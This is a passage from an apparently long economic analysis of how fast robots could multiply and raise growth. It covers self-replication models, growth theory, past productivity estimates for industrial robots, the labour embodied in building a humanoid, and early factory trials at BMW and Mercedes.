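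Running everything on electricity instead would reduce g from 0.79 to 0.50 with nuclear power, or to 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, both at the costs expected for 2030. The doubling time would rise from about 11 months to about a year and a half. The solar figure is probably too high, because four hours of storage would not keep a smelter running through a winter night.

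### Robots that get cheaper with experience

Binder's calculations hold technology fixed. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) estimates how fast the number of robots could double and how much that time would shorten with experience. One estimate starts from the wage of an American manual worker, about $40,000 a year. A robot working day and night would do three times as much work, and Davidson and Hadshar assume that good AI control would double that output, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If the robot cost $100,000, it would pay for a copy of itself in five months.

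They consider that too short. A robot's price includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, because the factory will keep producing for perhaps ten years. Doubling the number of robots every year would mean paying for whole new factories every year. Building them in weeks instead of a year or two would also be very expensive. These corrections raise the estimate to between one and two years, and cheap AI engineering and management bring it back to about one. In practice, Davidson and Hadshar tentatively expect the first doublings to take a few years each. They point out that production of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars has at times doubled about every two years.

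The calculation assumes that all output goes into more robots. In the comments below the post, a co-author acknowledges that the world now reinvests only about 20 per cent of its output, and that at this rate each doubling would take five times as long. A doubling time of one year would become five years.

Davidson and Hadshar's second question concerns experience curves, in which the cost of a product falls by a roughly constant percentage each time total production doubles. From past data, they expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. If the figure is three and the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, and the three after that take three months each. The number of robots then grows 512-fold in five and a quarter years, compared with nine years at a constant growth rate.

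Davidson and Hadshar extend the pattern until robots use 5 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, enough for about 100 trillion of them. Doubling times fall to a few days on their cautious assumption, a few hours on the middle one, and less than a second on the boldest. No factory could copy itself in under a second, so the pattern cannot hold over that whole range on the boldest assumption. Davidson and Hadshar warn that factories, machine tools and infrastructure may improve more slowly than robots and hold them back. Only the early doublings matter for a first measurable acceleration, and these depend much more on the starting cost and the rate of reinvestment.

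One reader objected that the learning rate should depend on how capable the AI is, because a more intelligent designer learns more from each robot built. A co-author replied that this would bring only a one-time gain. If AI learned ten times as much per robot, costs would fall as though ten times as many robots existed, but each later doubling of the number of robots would still cut costs by the same percentage. Doubling times might then fall to a month at 10 billion robots instead of 100 billion.

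The reader then asked whether a robot factory run by ten-year-olds would also suffer only a single setback and then improve at the normal rate. The author thought the children might stop improving much sooner, and that human designers might similarly reach a ceiling that more capable AI would pass. The author also accepted that AI might have a steeper curve. Neither had data comparing designers of different ability. The reader suggested figures for individual car makers, which would be a reasonable place to look.

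Another reader pointed out that the energy needed to make solar panels limits how fast a solar-powered factory can copy itself. A panel takes between one and four years to produce as much energy as went into making it, and the reader concluded that the factory could not copy itself any faster than that. The actual limit is slightly looser. If a panel takes T years to produce that much energy, and all of its output goes into making new panels, the number of panels grows at a rate of 1/T and doubles in about 0.7T. With present panels, the shortest possible doubling time is therefore between 0.7 and 2.8 years, before counting batteries or the energy that the rest of the factory uses. Better panels could relax this limit, but doubling times of a few months are unlikely in the early years of a solar-powered expansion.

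### Conclusions from growth theory

General models of economic growth also predict a large acceleration. Trammell and Korinek begin with the case where machines substitute perfectly for people:

output = A × K + B × L

K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers, and A can be read as the number of machines that one machine builds in a year. Once machines can build more machines, output grows exponentially just from adding more of them. If A also rises, because people or AI keep inventing better machines, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production is enough for a dramatic acceleration under almost any standard assumptions. The effect of automating research but not production is less certain.

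The capital-goods industries alone could drive such growth. Machines might copy themselves while shops, schools and hospitals still depended on human staff. If those services could not replace people with machines, labour would still limit consumption. An industrial boom could then be obvious in the figures for machinery and construction while households gained much less.

The *Limits to Explosive Growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, criticises projections of this kind for relying on a model in which extra capital never becomes less useful. For robots, the assumption has some justification. Extra machines become less useful today largely because there are too few people to run them, and a robot economy would build the workers too. But it could not build more land. When Trammell and Korinek add a fixed resource that earns 5 per cent of income, long-run growth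 becomes

output growth = growth in total factor productivity ÷ 0.05

Total factor productivity grew by 0.8 per cent in the United States in 2025. This would imply long-run output growth of 16 per cent a year, with output doubling in a little over four years. That is more than ten times the growth the same formula gives when capital earns only a third of income, as it does now. Without new technology, however, growth in this version would eventually stop. Binder's yearly doublings could therefore last only for a limited time, though there might be several of them.

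Erdil and Besiroglu use a more demanding threshold, which they call explosive growth, of world output rising by more than 30 per cent in a year. In one of their models, output grows this fast if the capital cost of an artificial worker is no more than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that the economy saves. They estimate that the computing hardware needed to match one person costs about $15,000, so saving 20 per cent of output would be enough.

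That figure covers only a mind, and physical work also needs a body. If a $30,000 robot replaced one worker, the total would be $45,000 and the required saving rate would be 43 per cent. A $100,000 robot would require a saving rate of 83 per cent, which no economy could plausibly sustain. If the $30,000 robot could do the work of 4.4 people by running day and night, 26 per cent would be enough. Whether growth reaches this threshold therefore depends on how much work each robot replaces, even after full automation becomes technically possible.

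After weighing nine counterarguments, Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that explosive growth is plausible but that nobody should be highly confident of it. They cite regulation, the possible difficulty of expanding land, energy and capital quickly, and uncertainty about how fast automation would proceed. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth before 2100 at about even, but warn against confidence in that estimate too. Trammell and Korinek decline to give probabilities. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, wrote that Binder's analyses show that such an expansion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

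## The historical record: when earlier machines showed up in growth figures

No economy has yet built robots without human workers, so the models of self-reproducing industry have not been tested directly. But factories have used industrial robots for decades, and several economists have tried to measure how much growth they added, with enormously different results. For Germany between 1995 and 2005, one method gives less than 0.01 percentage points a year, and another gives more than 0.6.

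### Comparing industries that bought more and fewer robots

Graetz and Michaels (2015) made the first systematic estimate in *Robots at Work*. They compared 14 industries in 17 countries (the United States, South Korea, Australia and 14 in Europe) between 1993 and 2007. In that time the average number of robots per million hours worked rose from 0.58 to 1.48, and the later figure is equivalent to about one robot for every 350 full-time workers.

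Graetz and Michaels ranked all 238 combinations of country and industry by how much robot use had grown, and found that output per hour had risen faster near the top of the ranking. After allowing for the separate trends of each country and each industry, productivity growth was about 2.5 percentage points a year higher at the top than at the bottom. From this they calculated that if robot use had stayed at its 1993 level, productivity in the robot-using industries would have been about 16 per cent lower in 2007. These industries produce about a third of output, so productivity in the whole economy would have been about 5 per cent lower, equivalent to 0.36 percentage points of growth a year over the 14 years. The published version, *Robots at work* (2018), gives 0.37.

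Confirming a gain of that size from national statistics would take about 31 years of data, even at the lower noise level of one percentage point. Graetz and Michaels could detect it only by comparing industries.

Such comparisons leave open whether robots caused the growth or whether fast-growing industries simply bought more robots. To separate the two, Graetz and Michaels used a measure that should predict where robots went but not otherwise affect growth: the share of each American industry's working hours in 1980 that went to jobs robots could later do, such as welding and assembly. Industries with more of these jobs adopted more robots after 1993, and their productivity grew faster. Where these industries still had no robots in 1993, they had not grown noticeably faster than others over the previous 14 years. This is good evidence that growth did not simply attract the robots, but it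 cannot exclude another change after 1993 that helped the same industries, such as better computer-controlled machine tools.

The ranking is a more serious weakness. It treats every step up as equal, but robot use rose more than ten times as much in the top quarter as in the next quarter down. When Graetz and Michaels used the actual number of robots per hour and allowed for industry trends, the estimated effect on productivity became small and imprecise. Their headline figure so depends heavily on using a ranking, and it is little help in predicting what doubling the number of robots would do.

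In *The contribution of robots to productivity and GDP growth in advanced economies*, Cette, Spiezia and Nobile cite two later studies that point to a smaller effect. Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner (2024) left out industries that hardly use robots, which roughly halved the estimated effect. Almeida and Sequeira (2024) extended the data to 2017 and found that the effect more than halved between the first decade and the second. Halving the original estimate would give about 0.18 percentage points a year.

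### Counting robots at their cost

Growth accounting offers a check that does not rely on correlations. It multiplies the growth in robots per hour worked by robots' share of income, which is the yearly cost of owning them all divided by GDP. The yearly cost of one robot is its price multiplied by the sum of the interest rate, the rate of wear and the rate at which robot prices fall. A $50,000 robot costs $8,500 a year if interest is 4 per cent, wear is 10 per cent and prices fall by 3 per cent.

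Cette and colleagues applied this method to 29 advanced economies from 1960 to 2022. They then repeated the calculation with an income share derived from the regressions of Graetz and Michaels. The second version also includes gains in total factor productivity.

| Country and period | Cost method (points a year) | Regression method, without productivity gains | Regression method, total |
|---|---|---|---|
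| United States, 2005–2022 | 0.0011 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Germany, 1995–2005 | 0.0088 | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| Germany, 2005–2022 | 0.0036 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| Japan, 1975–1995 | 0.0001 | 0.19 | 0.78 |

The last two columns start from the results of Graetz and Michaels, so they do not confirm them. The cost method gives Japan a smaller contribution than Germany in 1975–1995, although Japan had many more robots per hour worked, so some of the Japanese data are probably wrong. The robot counts begin only in 1983, so Cette and colleagues estimated the number of robots in earlier years from each country's stock of computers, software and telecommunications equipment.

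The same gap appears in the data that Graetz and Michaels used. Robots supplied 0.64 per cent of all capital services, the yearly value of using buildings and equipment. If capital earns 40 per cent of income, robots earned about 0.26 per cent of income. The number of robots per hour worked grew by 6.7 per cent a year. Multiplying that rate by the robots' share of income gives a contribution to growth of 0.017 percentage points a year, about a twentieth of their regression estimate.

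Part of the gap comes from undervaluing the robots. The IFR's prices exclude software, accessories and the engineering needed to install a robot, and the full cost may be three times as high. The prices also miss improvements in quality. List prices fell by about half between 1990 and 2005, but by about four fifths after adjusting for quality, which implies that quality rose by about 6 per cent a year. Tripling robots' income share and adding 6 percentage points to the growth of the robot stock raises the contribution to about 0.1 percentage points. This estimate is generous because it treats old robots as if they had improved as fast as new ones.

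The two remaining estimates are 0.1 points, from a generous cost calculation, and 0.18 points, from halving the regression result. Robots may have produced more than they cost, for example because firms reorganised their production lines around them. The regression estimate may also include gains from other improvements. The evidence supports an average contribution of at most about 0.1 to 0.2 points a year, and the true figure could be well below that.

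The regression estimates also depend on how many robots a country adds rather than how many it already has. Japan had more robots per hour worked than any other country in the data until 2011. Yet their estimated contribution fell from 0.78 points a year in 1975–1995 to minus 0.12 in 1995–2005, when robot use declined, and was zero after that. Cette, Devillard and Spiezia (2023) found significant contributions in Germany and Japan before 1995, in France and Italy over the next decade, and in several Eastern European countries after 2005, as car makers and other manufacturers moved production there.

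South Korea may now be in a similar position to Japan. It has 1,066 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, the most in the world (IFR, 2026), but yearly installations have hardly changed since 2019. If they stay flat, the number of robots in use will stop growing once retirements match installations.

### How many workers each robot replaced

In *Robots and Jobs* (2017), Acemoglu and Restrepo studied employment and wages from 1990 to 2007 in American commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work. They estimated each area's exposure to robots from its earlier mix of industries and the growth of robot use in each industry. A local or national slump might affect both robot purchases and jobs, so they used robot adoption in other advanced economies to isolate the effect of better technology.

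The published version of *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) estimates that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent. The 2017 draft equated a 0.18-point fall in that share with three lost jobs per robot, so a 0.2-point fall corresponds to about 3.3. MIT's business school puts the total loss at about 400,000 jobs.

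This estimate of jobs lost per robot is one of the few large-scale measurements relating robots to human work, but it is a poor substitute for a count of worker-equivalents. It includes jobs that disappeared because laid-off workers spent less in local shops, and perhaps some that other new equipment replaced. It also subtracts jobs that cheaper production created. In the draft, the national total ranged from 3 to 5.6 jobs lost per robot, depending on assumptions about trade between areas and about which job losses to attribute to robots.

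If one robot were equivalent to 3.3 workers, the world average of 152 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees would equal about 5 per cent of human labour in manufacturing. In South Korea the figure would be about 35 per cent.

Robots add less to output when the people they replace cannot move to other work. Acemoglu and Restrepo did not measure output, but their 2017 draft reports no offsetting job gains in any occupation or education group. Graetz and Michaels, by contrast, found no significant effect on total hours worked, although low-skilled workers seem to have lost some hours.

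### Computers and steam

Computers also spread widely before they had much visible effect on growth. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that they could be seen everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, then economists at the US Federal Reserve, later used the growth-accounting formula to show that much of this was because computers were such a small part of the capital stock that even very fast growth in computing equipment added little to output. If income from computers is half a per cent of total income, for example, 25 per cent annual growth in the stock of computers adds only about 0.1 percentage points to annual output growth.

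Information technology made a large contribution to growth once it was a substantial part of capital. O'Mahony and Timmer, whom Graetz and Michaels cite, estimate that it added 0.6 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the European Union and 1.0 in the United States between 1995 and 2005. In the 17 countries that Graetz and Michaels studied, information technology supplied about 11 per cent of capital services, or roughly 4.4 per cent of income. At that share, growth of 14 per cent a year in information technology services adds 0.6 points, and growth of 23 per cent adds 1.0.

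Falling prices slow the rise in machines' share of income. The American price index for information-processing equipment fell by almost 8 per cent a year from 1990 to 2005. At that pace, the quantity of equipment must grow about 8 percentage points faster than GDP in current dollars to keep the same share of income. The same applies to robots if their prices fall quickly, although lower prices also encourage firms to buy more of them.

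Steam took even longer to affect growth. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam added little to British growth for decades. From 1850 to 1910 it added about 0.35 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. Steam, too, had to become a large part of the economy's equipment before it could raise growth that much.

Brookings' *Robots are infiltrating the growth statistics* concludes from these comparisons that the robotics revolution is probably "going to be a big, big deal", because information technology contributed two to three times as much as robots but received five times the investment. However, the figures for steam and information technology come from growth accounting, while the figure for robots comes from regressions by Graetz and Michaels. When economists use growth accounting for robots too, they find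 a contribution far below that of steam or computers.

### The income share robots would need

The growth-accounting formula also gives the share of income that robots would need to earn to add half a percentage point to annual growth. If human hours stay constant, that share is 0.5 divided by the yearly percentage growth of the robot stock. If the stock grows by 10 per cent a year, robots would have to earn 5 per cent of all income.

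Industrial robots now earn far less. The stock of 5 million grew by 9 per cent in 2025, according to the IFR. The IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) values yearly installations at a record $16.7 billion. The latest yearly count when it was published was 542,000 robots, which gives a price of about $31,000 each. At a yearly cost of 17 per cent of the price, as in the earlier example, the whole stock earns about $26 billion a year. World output is roughly $115 trillion, so the robots' share is about 0.02 per cent, or 0.07 per cent if the full cost of an installed robot is three times its price. Growth of 9 per cent a year in the stock then adds between 0.002 and 0.006 percentage points to world growth.

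Another way to value robots is by the human work they replace. If each robot does the work of 3.3 people, 5 million robots do a little under half a per cent as much work as the world's 3.6 billion or so workers. With a weight of 0.6 on labour, this is equivalent to an income share of 0.27 per cent, and robots contribute about 0.025 percentage points to growth.

| Yearly growth of the stock | Income share needed for half a point | Robots needed, at today's price | Robots needed, at three times the price | Robots needed, if each replaces 3.3 workers |
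|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 5.6% | 1.2 billion | 410 million | 100 million |
| 20% | 2.5% | 550 million | 180 million | 45 million |
| 50% | 1% | 220 million | 73 million | 18 million |
| 100% | 0.5% | 110 million | 37 million | 9 million |

The last column is probably too optimistic. At the world's average labour income of about $19,000 a year, a robot that replaced 3.3 workers would save $63,000 a year and cost no more than about $16,000. Firms would then have a strong reason to install many more robots than they do, unless suitable jobs were scarce. The cost-based columns may be too pessimistic, because they leave out any value a robot produces beyond its cost.

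Even on the optimistic figure, a robot stock growing at today's rate would need to be 20 times its present size. At 9 per cent a year, the stock would take about 35 years to reach 100 million robots, and the number needed would rise as the human workforce grew. The IFR forecasts that installations will rise by 9 per cent in 2026 and then by about 7 per cent a year until 2029, so conventional factory robots alone are unlikely to make the stock grow much faster.

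### Why past robots are an imperfect guide

Industrial robots have worked in a small part of the economy. In 2021, makers of vehicles and other transport equipment had about 45 per cent of the world's stock of them, and electronics and electrical firms another 30 per cent, according to Cette and colleagues. Construction had almost none in 1993, when Graetz and Michaels' data begin, so the studies contain very little direct evidence about robots on building sites.

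The narrow range of tasks may also explain why additional robots seemed to bring diminishing gains. Once a car plant has automated its welding, another welding arm has little left to do. A robot that could switch tasks would not run out of work so soon. The falling returns are therefore better evidence of the limits of fixed arms than of those of a general-purpose robot, if one is ever built.

Past robots also could not build more robots without people. Graetz and Michaels assume in their theoretical model that industries can obtain as many robots as they want at a price set outside the model. This assumption is reasonable for a car maker buying welding arms, but it rules out feedback in which robots help produce more robots at lower prices. Their estimate therefore cannot be used to test whether that feedback would produce rapid growth.

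It also does not cover the countries where robots have spread most. Graetz and Michaels left out Japan because the definition used in its robot counts had changed, and China because comparable figures for output and hours began only in 1999. China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59 per cent of the world total.

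## Estimates of the human labour needed to build a robot

How soon robots could help produce more robots depends partly on how much human labour each one takes to build. The total, from mining and making parts to final assembly, is called embodied labour. Nobody appears to have measured it for a humanoid, but factory staffing, prices and official employment tables can each be used to make a rough estimate. Together, these estimates suggest that a $30,000 robot takes several hundred hours of human work, mostly at suppliers rather than in the robot factory.

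### Factory staffing

According to Agility Robotics' *Opening RoboFab* (2023), the company's factory in Salem, Oregon, would employ more than 500 people at full capacity and could make more than 10,000 humanoids a year. At 1,920 working hours per person per year, these planned figures imply about 96 hours of labour per robot. The factory opened in late 2023 but had not begun mass production by September 2024, according to Salem Reporter's *Salem factory will start producing humanoid robots by the end of the year* (2024). Denain and Rivière put its output at only 150 to 500 robots a year.

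Denain and Rivière's own estimate is far lower. They project that 40,000 to 120,000 factory staff could make 10 million humanoids a year, or 8 to 23 hours of labour per robot.

Most of the gap comes from scale. Denain and Rivière calculate that making 10 million robots a year would require about 110 million square feet of factory, then assume that companies would staff it like a battery or car plant, with 0.4 to 1.1 workers per 1,000 square feet. Agility plans about seven. At that density, the same floor space would have nearly 790,000 workers, though Denain and Rivière point out that this extrapolation ignores economies of scale. They also suspect that the Salem factory's true capacity is about 60 per cent of its stated capacity, in which case 500 staff would spend a total of 160 hours on each robot.

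Unitree's *招股说明书* (2026), its share prospectus, gives actual production figures. The Chinese company, which ranks itself first in the world by humanoids shipped in 2025, made 5,716 humanoids and 26,032 four-legged robots that year. It had 123 production staff at the end of the year and spent 68 million yuan on outsourced workers, who mostly did simple assembly and testing. If an outsourced worker costs 100,000 yuan a year (about $14,500), that money paid for 680 people. Dividing everyone's hours among the products in proportion to their production cost gives roughly 130 hours per humanoid and a little under 30 per four-legged robot. If an outsourced worker costs 70,000 yuan, the estimate rises to about 170 hours per humanoid.

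Agility's plan is therefore close to what a factory needs at today's volumes, while the estimate of 8 to 23 hours is a projection for an industry several hundred times larger.

Building the factories adds little labour per robot. Denain and Rivière estimate that it would take about 40,000 people, who would work 77 million hours if construction lasted a year. The factories would make 100 million robots over ten years, so construction would take less than one hour per robot. The figure is higher in a rapid expansion, because builders have to add new factories before the old ones have made many robots. If output doubled every year, construction would take about 8 hours per robot. Neither figure includes the labour needed to make the steel, the concrete or the machines inside the factories.

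### Working back from the price

Staffing figures leave out suppliers, who do most of the labour. Materials and bought-in parts made up 82 per cent of Unitree's production costs in 2025, and direct labour only 8 per cent. A robot's price therefore also includes wages paid by suppliers and by their own suppliers.

If labour receives 60 per cent of a robot's price, the same as its share of income in American business, a $30,000 robot contains $18,000 of labour. Manufacturing workers in the United States cost their employers about $46.30 an hour including benefits, according to Amtec's *The State of U.S. Manufacturing Wages (2026 Benchmark Report)* (2026), which quotes official data. At that rate, $18,000 pays for about 390 hours of work. A $10,000 robot would require about 130 hours.

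The method gives wrong results when wages are low. Unitree's humanoids cost an average of 61,300 yuan to make, about $8,900 at the exchange rate in KrASIA's *What is the secret behind Unitree's high gross margins?* If 60 per cent of that pays for labour at 52 yuan an hour (100,000 yuan a year), each robot takes about 700 hours of human labour. That is nearly twice as much as the $30,000 robot takes, though Unitree's costs less than a third as much. The true figure may be somewhat lower because some imported materials, such as Nvidia's computing systems, come from companies that pay far higher wages. Imported materials make up around 20 per cent of Unitree's supply chain, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public*.

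High profits have the opposite effect, inflating estimates that start from a robot's price. Unitree sold its humanoids for an average of 166,400 yuan, and starting from that price instead of the production cost would give more than 1,900 hours. Some of the difference between price and production cost pays for research and sales staff, but much of it is profit.

### Official employment tables

Input-output tables can trace the labour in a product through every layer of suppliers. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses them to calculate how many jobs a million dollars of each industry's output supports. However, according to its *Employment and Total Requirements Matrix*, the agency withdrew these tables in February 2026 after finding an error in the underlying data and promised corrected ones with its next employment projections.

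The Economic Policy Institute's *Appendix Table A2* gives older figures, drawn from earlier versions of the same tables. The last column below converts the jobs into hours for a $30,000 product.

| American industry | Direct jobs per $1 million | Supplier jobs per $1 million | Hours per $30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metalworking machinery | 4.36 | 4.70 | 522 |
| Industrial machinery | 2.83 | 4.38 | 415 |
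| Other general-purpose machinery | 2.28 | 4.57 | 395 |
| Motor vehicle parts | 2.03 | 4.26 | 362 |
| Motor vehicles | 0.50 | 4.71 | 300 |

A $30,000 robot that resembled industrial machinery would therefore take 415 hours of labour to build, and a $10,000 one 138. These figures are close to the estimate from prices but not fully independent of it, since both depend on American labour costs. They are probably somewhat high for today, because wages and prices have risen since, so a million dollars now pays for fewer jobs.

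The comparison with cars helps explain the gap in the staffing figures. Car plants use only 29 direct hours per $30,000 of output, not far above Denain and Rivière's upper figure, while industrial machinery makers use 163. Suppliers, however, use about as many hours for cars (271) as for machinery (252). Making robots in the same volumes as cars might save most of the work in the final factory, but total embodied labour would fall by only about a quarter unless suppliers also became more productive.

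These tables cover only domestic jobs, so they omit workers abroad. Suppose that a fifth of the $30,000 is spent on imported parts, that 60 per cent of this pays for labour, and that the workers cost $7.50 an hour. Making the parts then takes 480 hours of labour, which raises the total from 415 hours to about 900. A reasonable range for a $30,000 robot is therefore 300 to 1,000 hours, depending mostly on where its parts come from.

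Design work is hard to allocate to individual robots. Unitree had 184 research and development staff at the end of 2025. Their time comes to about 10 hours for each robot the company made that year, and this figure would fall as production grew. It excludes work by the universities and other companies whose research Unitree draws on.

### How far costs could fall

*How quickly could robots scale up*, by Benjamin Todd, starts from a humanoid that costs about $100,000, with perhaps 10,000 made a year. Todd assumes that costs fall by 20 per cent with each doubling of production, which is near the middle of the 5 to 40 per cent range across industries. A thousandfold increase in production, or about ten doublings, would cut the cost to about $10,000. Since a humanoid contains about a tenth as much material as a car, Todd thinks that $1,000 might eventually be possible, or $2,000 if fine motor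 control stays expensive. By the price method, a $2,000 robot would take 26 hours of American labour in total.

Unitree's accounts provide an early test of the learning rate. Between 2024 and 2025, its humanoid sales rose from 412 to 5,215, or 3.7 doublings, and the average production cost fell from about 80,100 yuan to 61,300. Costs therefore fell by only 7 per cent per doubling, and part of that fall came from selling a larger share of smaller robots. At that rate, ten doublings would halve costs, whereas Todd's 20 per cent would cut them by nine tenths. One year at one company is weak evidence, but it suggests that Todd's rate is far from guaranteed. However, Todd's starting cost looks too high for small humanoids, which Unitree already makes for less than a tenth of that amount.

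One reader of Todd's post rejected the comparison with cars, arguing that a humanoid with many precise joints is more like a surgical robot or a chipmaking machine, which workers still largely build by hand. The reader expected the move from laboratory to mass production to take 20 years. Unitree increased its output tenfold in a single year, so this view looks too pessimistic for simple humanoids, but it may still apply to robots with hands as capable as a person's.

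### How long a robot must work to repay its labour

A robot repays its embodied labour once it has done as many hours of human-standard work as people spent making it:

payback time in years = embodied hours ÷ (hours run per year × effectiveness)

Effectiveness here means speed relative to a human multiplied by the share of the job that the robot does without help.

| Embodied labour | Full effectiveness, 6,000 hours a year | One-fifth effectiveness, 6,000 hours a year | One-fifth effectiveness, 1,920 hours a year |
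|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 1 week | 4 weeks | 14 weeks |
| 400 hours | 3.5 weeks | 17 weeks | 54 weeks |
| 1,000 hours | 9 weeks | 43 weeks | 135 weeks |

Repairs lengthen these times. Todd assumes that a robot lasts three years and that maintenance costs 33 per cent of its price each year, so lifetime repairs cost about as much as the robot. If repairs also take as much labour as building the robot, they add little to the time for a robot that works at full effectiveness. But a robot at one-fifth effectiveness that runs only during the day shift does 1,152 hours of human-standard work in three years. If it took 400 hours to build, it would need about 19 months to do as much work as had gone into building and repairing it. If it took 1,000 hours, repairs would take another 1,000, and it would wear out before it had done that much work, unless lighter use made it last much longer.

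Binder estimates that a $30,000 robot would pay for itself in six weeks if each hour of its work were worth $30. This estimate measures payback in money instead of labour. If the robot were one-fifth as effective, payback would take 30 weeks.

The calculation leaves out running costs, which matter much more for a less effective robot. Todd estimates that electricity would cost 3 cents an hour, but thinks the AI to control a robot might at first cost as much as $10 an hour, based on the price of OpenAI's then most expensive model. A fully effective robot would still save $20 an hour and pay for itself in nine weeks. A robot one-fifth as effective would do only $6 worth of work an hour, so it would lose money however cheap the hardware was. Todd expects this problem to be temporary, because the computing needed for a given ability falls about threefold each year. After six years the AI would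 cost about a cent an hour, and the total cost of running a robot could eventually drop below 20 cents an hour.

Human labour is unlikely to be the main obstacle to building the first large fleets. Building 10 million robots at 400 hours each would take 4 billion hours, a year's work for about 2.1 million people. Most of these people would work for suppliers, so the total is much larger than Denain and Rivière's 40,000 to 120,000 factory staff. If the robots ran 6,000 hours a year at four-fifths effectiveness, they would do the work of 25 million people. If they ran only a day shift at one-fifth effectiveness, they would do the work of 2 million, about the number needed to build them.

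### Why robots would not double that fast

If embodied labour were the only limit, robot numbers could grow very fast, because a fully effective robot running 6,000 hours in a year could do all the work needed to make 15 more. But Binder finds that an automated economy would take about a year to double, and that the present economy would take several years to double for the first time.

Labour cannot produce anything without equipment and materials. Building fifteen times as many robots would take far more gears, motors and steel, and the machine tools and power plants to make them. Binder notes that the necessary machine tools are in short supply. The official employment figures include some of the labour needed to make equipment, but only for the amount that today's slowly growing industries buy. Doubling output every year would take much more equipment.

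New factories also take time to build, even if they take few working hours per robot. Denain and Rivière report that Tesla's Shanghai plant, one of the fastest large examples, went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Ford needed eight to ten months to convert an existing plant in Louisville, Kentucky, to electric cars. A robot that takes 3.5 weeks to do as much labour as went into building it could do ten times that much in eight months, but it could not add to the output of an unfinished factory. Todd's critical reader also says that a large factory depends on several layers of suppliers and can stop when a single part is missing. All of those suppliers would have to expand at a similar pace.

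### How much of the work robots already do

The other limit is that robots can do only part of the work of building robots. As in the construction model, if robots do a share s of the hours, the same number of people can build at most 1 ÷ (1 − s) times as many robots. Output could rise by up to 25 per cent if robots did a fifth of the work, and at most double if they did half.

Nobody seems to have measured this share in robot or car factories. The earlier, uncertain estimate from robot density, counting each robot as 3.3 workers, put it at about 5 per cent for manufacturing worldwide and 35 per cent in South Korea. Much manual work remains. BLS counted 143,310 team assemblers, 59,550 machinists and 63,880 welders in American machinery manufacturing in 2025, although factories have had welding robots for decades. Car plants, which have more robots than most factories, need much less direct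 labour per dollar of output, but this is partly because they buy in more of the product from suppliers, which still employ many people.

Robot makers do not appear to have automated their own production more than other manufacturers. OPB (2023) reported that Agility intended Digit robots to help build other robots in Salem, alongside a planned 500 employees. When Unitree's orders surged in 2025, it could not recruit staff quickly enough and more than tripled its spending on outsourced workers. All its machinery had originally cost 13 million yuan, about a fifth of what it spent on those workers that year. This suggests that people do most of Unitree's assembly by hand.

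That may change, because in early 2026 Unitree completed a pilot test in its own factory in which robots running its AI model assembled joint motors without human control. The company also plans automated production lines to reduce its use of outsourced labour. Direct labour makes up 8 per cent of Unitree's production costs, or about 95 of the roughly 700 hours of human labour in each humanoid. If robots did all of this direct labour and the displaced workers moved to suppliers, the same number of people could make only about 16 per cent more robots. Doubling output with the same number of people would also require robots to do more than 40 per cent of the work at the companies that supply the metal, motors and electronics.

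## How much of a human's work robots do now, and why they lag

How quickly robots can take over such work depends on their effectiveness, which was 0.2 or 0.8 in earlier examples. The few humanoid trials with published figures suggest 0.1 to 0.5, and the upper end applies only to repetitive jobs that engineers chose because they suit a robot.

### Humanoids in car plants

One of the longest trials took place at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where the American company Figure tested a humanoid called Figure 02. The robot picked sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them to within 5 millimetres on a fixture for industrial arms to weld. According to Figure's own account, *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, the robot worked ten-hour shifts on weekdays and loaded more than 90,000 parts in just over 1,250 hours.

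The robot had to complete a cycle of three parts every 84 seconds. It loaded 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours, which works out to 30,000 cycles averaging 150 seconds each, or about 56 per cent of the required pace. Some of the shortfall may have been waiting time, because the number of cycles matches the number of cars, and the robot presumably had nothing to load when the line stopped. Figure also wanted the robot to place all three parts correctly in more than 99 per cent of cycles, with no human interventions, but does not report whether the robot met either target.

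BMW described the work more modestly than Figure did. BMW Group called an earlier test a trial run lasting several weeks, in which the robot inserted metal parts into fixtures. In February 2025 Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, said a "fleet" of its humanoids was already working for BMW. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that until some time in March a Figure robot had only practised outside production hours, and that a single robot then began the same limited task during production. The 1,250 hours fit that description, since one robot would work about that long in six months of shifts.

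Google DeepMind's trial with Mercedes-Benz involved a similar job. At working plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, an Apollo 2 humanoid made by the American company Apptronik picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the assembly line needed them. The robot used Google DeepMind's own model, Gemini Robotics 2.5. In November 2026, Google DeepMind reported a success rate of 96 per cent. It did not disclose how long the trial lasted, how many attempts it included or how fast the line ran, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement.

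A 4 per cent failure rate can use up a lot of human time. Suppose the robot handles a bracket every 20 seconds and fails on one in 25, and a person needs a minute to fix each failure. Each robot then takes up 12 per cent of that person's time, so one person can look after at most eight robots. For one person to look after 50, the robots would have to succeed about 99.3 per cent of the time.

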